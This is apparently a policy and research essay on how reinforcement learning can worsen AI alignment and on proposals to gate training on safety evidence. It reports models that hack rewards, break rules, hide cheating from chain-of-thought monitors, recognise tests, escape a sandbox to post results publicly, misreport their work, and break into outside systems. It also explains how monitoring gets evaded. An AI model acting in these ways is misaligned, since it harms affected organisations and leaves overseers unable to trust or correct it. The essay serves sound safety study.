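The experiment shows that this can happen in realistic environments. It does not measure how often it happens in a normal run, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about the cheats. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have followed it up outside a company's production training, with public code and checkpoints. The title of their study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), suggests that they reproduced the effect only in part. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 checkpoints and found no such misconduct,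 but successful reward hacking was very rare in that training run, so there was little cheating that could have led to other misconduct.

RL can also teach a model to break rules while it does useful work. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that a model can complete within the rules, but in which breaking a rule earns more reward than any strategy that follows them. In one task, the model completes jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service doesn't enforce the limit, and exceeding it lets the model complete more jobs. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once with a reward for the work alone and once with a penalty for breaking a rule at any point.

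| Task with a limit on requests | Before RL | RL for work alone | RL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work done, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Each figure comes from 48 attempts. The model trained only for work had really become more capable. When Shen raised the limit to allow the extra requests, it did 0.999 of the possible work, compared with 0.834 before training. A developer who measured only the work would judge the run successful.

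The penalty works because of a simple inequality. If $V_s$ is the highest reward available by breaking a rule, $V_c$ is the highest available within the rules, and λ is the penalty, then following the rules pays better when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

This assumes that the checker detects every violation. If it detects only a fraction *q*, the average penalty is *q*λ. With a reward gap of 0.3 and a penalty of 1, the checker would have to catch more than 30% of violations for the penalty to outweigh the gap, and training might still teach the model to commit the violations that the checker misses. Shen's checks were reliable because they were part of the simulated environment, but a developer can't build such checks for every rule that matters in practice.

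The effect of the penalty carried over to other tasks. On 32 new tasks in which the rules changed partway through, the model completed 89.1% without breaking a rule when trained with the penalty, and 53.1% when trained without it. But adding the penalty after the model had learned to break rules only partly corrected this behavior.

### Loss of refusals

Later training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The usual explanation is that this training changes the same weights without rewarding refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites earlier work that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. But reasoning models often go through supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

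In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen models about 1,400 harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or programming. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL with verifiable rewards and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

The average for RL hides some differences between models. These are the results on the largest of the five test sets, with 1,000 prompts:

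| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | RL on mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | RL on programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
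| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvement came from a mathematics model that refused few harmful requests to begin with. The 32-billion-parameter model, which refused most of them, got worse by about 6 points, more than chance would explain, but it did not get clearly worse on any of the four smaller sets. The results therefore support the claim that RL on mathematics does much less damage than fine-tuning, but not the claim that it does no damage.

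Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. With a penalty for drifting from a reference model, RL ideally ends with each way of answering, *r*, having a probability

$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is its probability in the reference model, $g(r)$ is its success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. RL makes successful ways of answering more common. If safe and unsafe ones succeed equally often, their shares don't change.

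Suppose a model follows the rules in 90% of attempts and breaks them in 10%, and following them succeeds half the time. If breaking them also succeeds half the time, rule-breaking stays at 10% after RL. If breaking them always succeeds and β is 0.1, the weights are $e^5$ (about 148) for following the rules and $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) for breaking them, so rule-breaking rises from 10% to 94%.

This explains how Cho and colleagues and Shen can both be right. Solving a mathematics problem correctly has little to do with refusing to help with a crime, so training on mathematics changes refusals little. In Shen's tasks, the model earns the extra reward by breaking the rule. Training a model to act on a computer is more like Shen's tasks, because permissions and security barriers often get in the way of finishing a task.

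RL can also strengthen refusals when the reward favors them. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL aimed at safety made a Qwen model refuse more harmful requests in nearly every category. A reasoning model trained this way scored 49.7% on the science test GPQA, compared with 49.2% before, so its reasoning did not measurably decline. Fine-tuning for safety lowered the score to 47.5%.

### Growing evaluation awareness

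In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI ran alignment tests on checkpoints from a part of o3's RL that trained only its capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, for example, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Over this part of training, the share of answers in which the model wrote that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests.

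*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examines the same run more closely. "Metagaming" is any reasoning about how someone might grade or watch the model that goes beyond what the task mentions. It includes evaluation awareness, but also cases where a model wonders about hidden tests without deciding whether it is in training or in use. Metagaming rose in both alignment and capability tests, and more recent RL runs showed the same trend.

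In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the rise. Another test had two versions. In one, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, and its awareness of the test rose during training. Awareness did not rise in the other version, where a low score would block deployment. The model also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, so a search for the word "test" would miss much of this reasoning.

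OpenAI suggests that RL with a lot of compute may tend to produce metagaming in any sufficiently capable model, because RL reinforces whatever reasoning leads to a high score, and working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any environment.

The rate of misaligned actions went up and down during this part of o3's training but showed no significant overall change. A test can still be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it suspects a test 20.6% of the time, the measured rate falls to 8.1%, and at 80% it falls to 2.8%, although the model would behave no better in real use.

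In one of the most encouraging results, Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests, many of them unlike the training tasks. But the researchers also found that some of the good behaviour was caused by the model's awareness that it was being tested, so the training may have a smaller effect outside tests.

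Later alignment training had mixed effects on o3. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped writing about the grader. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%). In the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

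### Falling monitorability

A developer can check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, as long as the model writes down what it is actually doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested how RL affects this kind of monitoring in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

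The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found reasoning that contained a plan to cheat. At first this seemed to help. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor missed most cases. The penalty depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid it by leaving the cheating out.

OpenAI now tries to keep the chain of thought out of grading, which Mowshowitz lists among the safeguards in the company's September 2026 guidelines. The rule is easy to break by mistake, because giving a grader the whole transcript also gives it the reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought.

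Monitorability could also fall without direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives three possible reasons. Length limits may lead the model to write less, the model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards, and random noise in the updates may gradually change how the model writes.

In practice, OpenAI found little change in monitorability over two of its largest RL runs. It used 13 evaluations, which tested, for instance, whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a model had used a planted hint. Monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI stresses that these are only two runs and that much larger ones might give a different result. It also reports, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, that models have trouble controlling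 their written reasoning. This is reassuring because it makes it hard for them to hide anything there.

GPT-6 Astra makes both findings less reassuring. Transformer reports that, according to its system card, the model is much harder to monitor than earlier models, can leave incriminating information out of its visible reasoning, and is unusually aware of evaluations.

RL may not be the cause of the loss in monitorability. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI expected larger pretrained models to be harder to monitor at the same level of ability, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It found that a smaller model that thought for longer could be almost as capable and easier to monitor. OpenAI also used a new technique, recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra, though it says this explains little or none of the loss.

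### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

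The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. Jain says in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that any work on safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A model must be able to get past some obstacles to be useful, but training it to do so may also lead it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to overcome.

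This resembles Shen's result, in which rewarding finished work led to both more work and more rule-breaking. An earlier OpenAI model had a similar problem while working on a public benchmark. It was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

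OpenAI traced some of the unwanted behaviour to its models being worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts. Training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. Some overreach may therefore happen because a model has forgotten a limit, even if it has no preference for reward over rules.

OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra and hopes to use it for further RL runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. This suggests OpenAI thinks post-training caused the problem, or at least can fix it. But a base model is expensive, so OpenAI would have a reason to try reusing this one even if it weren't sure.

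The case doesn't show that RL caused the decline. The press reports give no test scores and don't explain how the two models' training differed. OpenAI may have changed the environments, the graders, the amount of RL or several of these. A more persistent model also has more opportunities to overstep in each task, so it could break more rules in total without being more likely to break one at any given opportunity. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on checkpoints from before and after the RL stage, or compare two runs that differ in only one respect.

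By contrast, GPT-6 Astra seems to be better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports this and credits improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. The assessment is the company's own, and the model's high evaluation awareness makes it harder to trust. If it is right, a large RL stage doesn't have to make alignment worse.

### Short episodes and long-range goals

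Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues that current RL is unlikely to produce the most dangerous kind of misalignment. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, he said that developers run RL on tasks that last a week at most. He therefore expects models to learn to pursue short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-range goals that would lead them to seek power.

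The argument fits much of the evidence. Within a single task, the models in these experiments cheated on a test, exceeded a limit on requests or hid what they had done. OpenAI found that even when o3 reasoned most elaborately about graders, it didn't resemble the malicious characters that some other experiments have produced. This kind of reward-seeking can still do serious damage, since a model may break into another company's systems to finish one task.

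The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that training tasks are getting longer. OpenAI says its long-running models may act on their own for days or even weeks. This describes how the models operate, not how long their training episodes last, but developers have good reason to train models on tasks like the ones the models will later do.

A model can also learn more than the reward directly favours. Anthropic trained a model on short programming tasks, and afterwards it reasoned about malicious goals, though no reward had depended on them. Keeping training episodes short therefore doesn't reliably limit the goals a model may develop, although this result doesn't show that the model would pursue such goals consistently over months.

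### Whether the damage grows with RL compute

In a fixed set of environments, more training can make rule-breaking much more common. Shen compared a run in which a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking with one in which all of them did. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable rule-breaking on the task with limited requests was 18.8% in the first run and 81.3% in the second. But when the first run continued to 128 updates, its rate reached 97.9%, so removing most of the bad tasks had only delayed the problem.

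A longer run also gives the model more chances to discover a rare cheat, and GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. In Anthropic's experiment, the wider misconduct appeared when the model learned to cheat, so such damage may appear suddenly rather than grow in proportion to compute.

The other changes show no common trend. The case for growth with RL is strongest for evaluation awareness, because OpenAI saw it rise in several runs and there is a plausible reason for it to rise in almost any environment. Refusals changed little in short runs on mathematics and programming, but those runs don't reliably predict what happens in long runs on computer tasks. Monitorability held up in the two large runs that OpenAI examined in 2025. It later declined in GPT-6 Astra, but that model was new and came with a new technique, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of RL compute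 alone.

Shen's model had only 4 billion parameters, and Shen notes that nobody has tested whether the increase in violations is greater in larger models. Stronger models may follow simple rules more reliably, but they can also find violations that a weaker model would miss.

On this evidence, alignment doesn't decline in every RL run, and what the environments reward predicts the damage better than the amount of compute does. A long run whose verifiers detect cheating and rule-breaking may leave a model better behaved than a short run whose verifiers don't. Extra compute is most dangerous when the environments contain an unnoticed flaw, because the model has more time to find it and practice exploiting it.

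## Making continued training conditional on evidence of safety

Since compute is a poor guide to a model's alignment, a developer has to examine the model itself. Under an alignment gate, RL could continue past a checkpoint only with enough evidence that the model still behaves as its developers intend. The argument for such a gate has four premises:

- RL can make a model's alignment worse.
- A misaligned model can cause harm before anyone deploys it.
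- Later training may hide the fault without removing it.
- A test at a checkpoint can detect the fault.

If all four are true, a developer that checks only at the end of a run may be too late to prevent the harm and may no longer be able to detect the fault.

### How well the premises hold up

The experiments on reward hacking and rule-breaking, along with OpenAI's experience, support the claim that RL can worsen alignment. In August 2026, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. But RL doesn't damage every model, and a gate delays every run it covers. If one run in 20 develops a serious fault and each check takes two days, the developer accepts 40 days of delay for every fault it finds. That delay is hard to justify for stopping a small model from cheating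 on mathematics problems, but well worth accepting to stop a leading model from attacking computer networks.

The claim about harm before deployment has the most direct evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. One could reply that this calls for better containment rather than evidence of alignment. An opinion article, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), compares AI companies with drug companies, which develop dangerous compounds in their laboratories but need approval to sell them. It argues that developers should keep advancing but be more careful about what they release.

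The comparison with drugs works only if the laboratory can contain what it makes, and a model, unlike a compound, may try to escape. OpenAI's approach is partly consistent with the objection. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI explains that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. But it concludes from the July incident that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models. Evidence of alignment therefore matters most when a model may be strong enough to defeat its containment.

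Another objection is that developers can repair a model afterwards. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with a model for long-running tasks. When the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Other repairs have worked less well. Penalising a model's written plans to cheat taught it to hide them, and Shen's late penalty only partly corrected rule-breaking.

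Testing during the run greatly reduces the compute a developer loses by returning to a checkpoint from before the fault, which is the most reliable repair. This is a better reason to test than the results above, which don't show that repair usually fails. Suppose a fault appears just after a test at $10^{23}$ FLOP of RL. A developer that tests at every doubling of RL compute finds it at $2 \times 10^{23}$ and has to discard half of the RL compute used so far. A developer that tests only at the end, at $8 \times 10^{23}$, would have to discard seven-eighths, so it has a strong incentive to patch the model instead.

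The weakest premise is that a test can detect the fault. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours says that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests around half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

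It is uncertain whether such tests overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone might grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Still, models that did better in the tests generally did better in real use too. Tests may therefore show that a checkpoint is worse than the previous one more reliably than they measure how often it will misbehave, provided both checkpoints recognise tests about equally often.

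### When the test becomes a target

A gate also changes what the test measures, because developers need the model to pass before they can continue training. They may add tasks similar to the test to the training data, or use the test's results in the reward. The model can then learn to pass while keeping the fault the test was meant to detect.

The same problem can arise without any training on the test. Suppose 30% of checkpoints have a serious fault, and the test passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. The chance that a checkpoint is faulty although it passed is

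$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 8\%$$

Suppose that after each failure the developer changes the model slightly, without removing the fault, and tests it again, for up to five attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, a faulty model passes at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, and a sound one almost always does. The chance that a passing model is faulty rises from 8% to 22%, not far below the 30% assumed before any test. A gate should therefore require developers to report every attempt, and evaluators should use new tasks after a failure.

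Developers can also turn a measure into a target by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the cases in which OpenAI exposed the chain of thought to its graders during training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Without an outside check, a regulator would have had only OpenAI's word that its monitoring evidence was still sound.

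OpenAI uses auditor agents, which are one way to keep tests fresh. These models receive a lot of compute to look for misbehaviour, and they change the task and try again depending on how the audited model responds. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI builds fixed tests from these findings and uses them to compare models and develop fixes. The more developers use a fixed test to develop fixes, the less a regulator can learn from a pass, so a gate should give more weight to new audits. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

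### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced two restrictions on RL. They were a response to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The first was a two-week pause in RL on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring.

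OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI made both decisions itself. The company now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but it published no score or failure rate that would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met a demanding requirement or an easy one.

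OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing activity within a run. It covers all RL and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which the August post does not clearly do for the run as a whole. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

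In September, after another security incident, OpenAI imposed a broader halt, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that RL and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but IT之家 dates it to 20 September and reports an 11-day halt, which fits the restart date.

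The evidence for resuming training was about containment. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access during frontier training. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

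### OpenAI's rules for later runs

Between the halt and the restart, OpenAI published its guidance on safety cases for frontier RL runs. It groups the safeguards under alignment, containment and monitoring, and covers training but not internal or external deployment. Before a run, developers should use both AI agents and people to check their training data for tasks that reward cheating. During the run, they should store uneditable records of what the model does and have a monitoring system that can stop the run automatically, as The Indian Express reports.

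Two of the recommendations, blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness and the rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, protect the evidence that a gate depends on. The Indian Express gives no value for the thresholds. Astra recognised around half of its alignment tests as tests, so it would probably have failed if a developer had set the threshold at 20%.

Without the rule against graders reading a model's reasoning, RL might teach the model to stop writing that it suspects a test. The model could then pass the awareness threshold even if it recognised tests as often as before. The rule doesn't fully solve this problem, because alignment training may also teach a model to stop writing about graders, as it possibly did with o3. A developer should therefore look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity as well as in its writing.

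According to Mowshowitz, the guidance would require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to all approve the run. It also asks for written dissents, in which staff explain before the run how it might go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He would count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up, because counting only successful attempts makes a model look better behaved than it is.

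On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews between stages that examine whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. IT之家 reports that the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff may take up to half an hour to assess an alert, so the human decision can take much longer than carrying out the order.

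A model that fails a review can stay in its sandbox and receive more RL, which may correct the fault or make it worse. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set a clearer limit on development. The company could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below, and the board could veto management's decisions (MediaNama, *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models*, 2023). That limit concerned dangerous capabilities, so a deceptive model with modest abilities would have passed.

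### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pausing particular environments targets the most likely source of misalignment.

Anthropic's best-known delay was to pretraining. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident triggered the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it makes that decision itself and has given no figure for satisfactory progress.

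Delaying pretraining doesn't stop a company from applying more RL to the models it already has. Anthropic's other steps affect RL more directly. It is reviewing its RL environments and has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

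Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule gives researchers time to study the new model and prevents the model from immediately helping to design its successor's RL training, though it doesn't limit that training itself.

### Amodei's five principles

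In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally and release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
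- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, internal use or further training through a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend this period.
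- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they didn't.

Unlike in current practice, someone outside the company could stop the training. To cover reasoning RL, though, the law would have to define when a company "starts training a new frontier model". If the term covers only new pretraining runs, a company could do a huge RL run on an existing base model without a new risk assessment. Legislators could prevent this by requiring an assessment at the start of any large RL stage.

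The prospects for such a law are uncertain. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate and 250 in the House.

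| Measure | Trigger | Evidence needed to continue | Who decides | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, August | Security incident; possible Critical cyber ability | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI | RL on models meant for deployment |
| OpenAI's hold, August | The same | Good behaviour and working safeguards in smaller runs | OpenAI | Its largest RL run |
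| OpenAI's halt, September | Another security incident | Containment that OpenAI had attacked and repaired | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use |
| OpenAI's guidance, September | A planned frontier RL run | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Three senior managers | RL |
| OpenAI's reviews, November | A move to the next stage | Sufficient combined protections | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | Internal and external deployment |
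| Anthropic's delay, November | None; a precaution | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic | Pretraining |
| Amodei's proposed law | Start of training, internal use or release | Risk assessment, outside tests, safety standards | Companies, then the authorities | Training and deployment |

### What a sound safety case requires

A safety case covers a system only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which draws on the older field of safety engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted for its own sketches of safety cases, also refers to a given application in a given environment. In addition to presenting good test results, the developer therefore has to state exactly what it claims is safe and explain why the results support that claim.

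A safety claim about an RL run would have to name the base model, the environments, the amount of RL compute and the sandbox. If the developer adds new tools halfway through, the original safety argument no longer applies. Anthropic's researchers think a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but they would ideally want an upper limit on the probability that training or deployment causes a catastrophe.

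Suppose a developer plans 10 million rollouts and argues that the model will try to escape in one rollout per million, that the sandbox will fail to stop 1% of the attempts, and that monitors will miss 5% of the escapes. The expected number of undetected escapes is

$$10^7 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

or a chance of about 0.5%. The calculation is only as good as its inputs, and they may not be independent. A model skilled enough to get out of the sandbox may also be skilled at avoiding monitors. If monitors miss half of the escapes instead of 5%, the chance rises tenfold, to about 5%. The developer therefore needs to test the monitors on attempts that actually defeat the sandbox, not just on clumsy ones.

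The rate of attempts is harder to establish. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million rollouts without an attempt, more than half as many as in R1-Zero's entire run. Those rollouts would also have to come from a model like the one in the planned run, because a stronger model may behave differently. A less strict pass mark is more practical. For example, 3,000 varied alignment tests without a serious violation would be evidence that the rate of such violations is below one in 1,000 on similar tasks, as long as the model didn't recognise that it was being tested.

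OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI is the closest thing to a structured argument that outsiders can examine. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions: that training didn't encourage it, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another, so a clean record in internal use is much weaker evidence if monitors can't detect such reasoning.

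Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to assess those conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Too weak, or too protective of large companies

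Many critics think voluntary gates can't survive competition. Rodriguez points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers each week it holds back, and that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The security consultant John Strand told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies had spent more than a year warning that safeguards were needed without introducing them. He called for outside oversight.

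Others also consider Amodei's proposed law too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing in the proposal would prevent AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a company from gaming them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

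Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more directly to the idea of a gate. They argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies might then continue as before, but with official approval. This objection is strong against any gate that a model can pass on weak evidence, but less so if an inconclusive test counts as a failure. If OpenAI had applied that rule to Astra, the testers' inability to reach a conclusion would have been enough to stop the release. However, the rule might block training for a long time, perhaps until researchers develop better tests.

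Critics on the other side fear that gates will protect the largest companies from competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that regulation for companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects this concern to the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

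Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would have no new duties. The burden would fall on companies trying to join the leaders. Monitoring costs grow with compute, but a secure cluster, a safety team and a detailed safety case are expensive even for a company's first large run. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests and publishing the standards. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that an intervention should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage or create a regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

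Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says both groups of critics have reason to object to the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. The industry drafted the bill in October 2026. It would override some state AI laws and, except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, restrict the government's power to block dangerous models.
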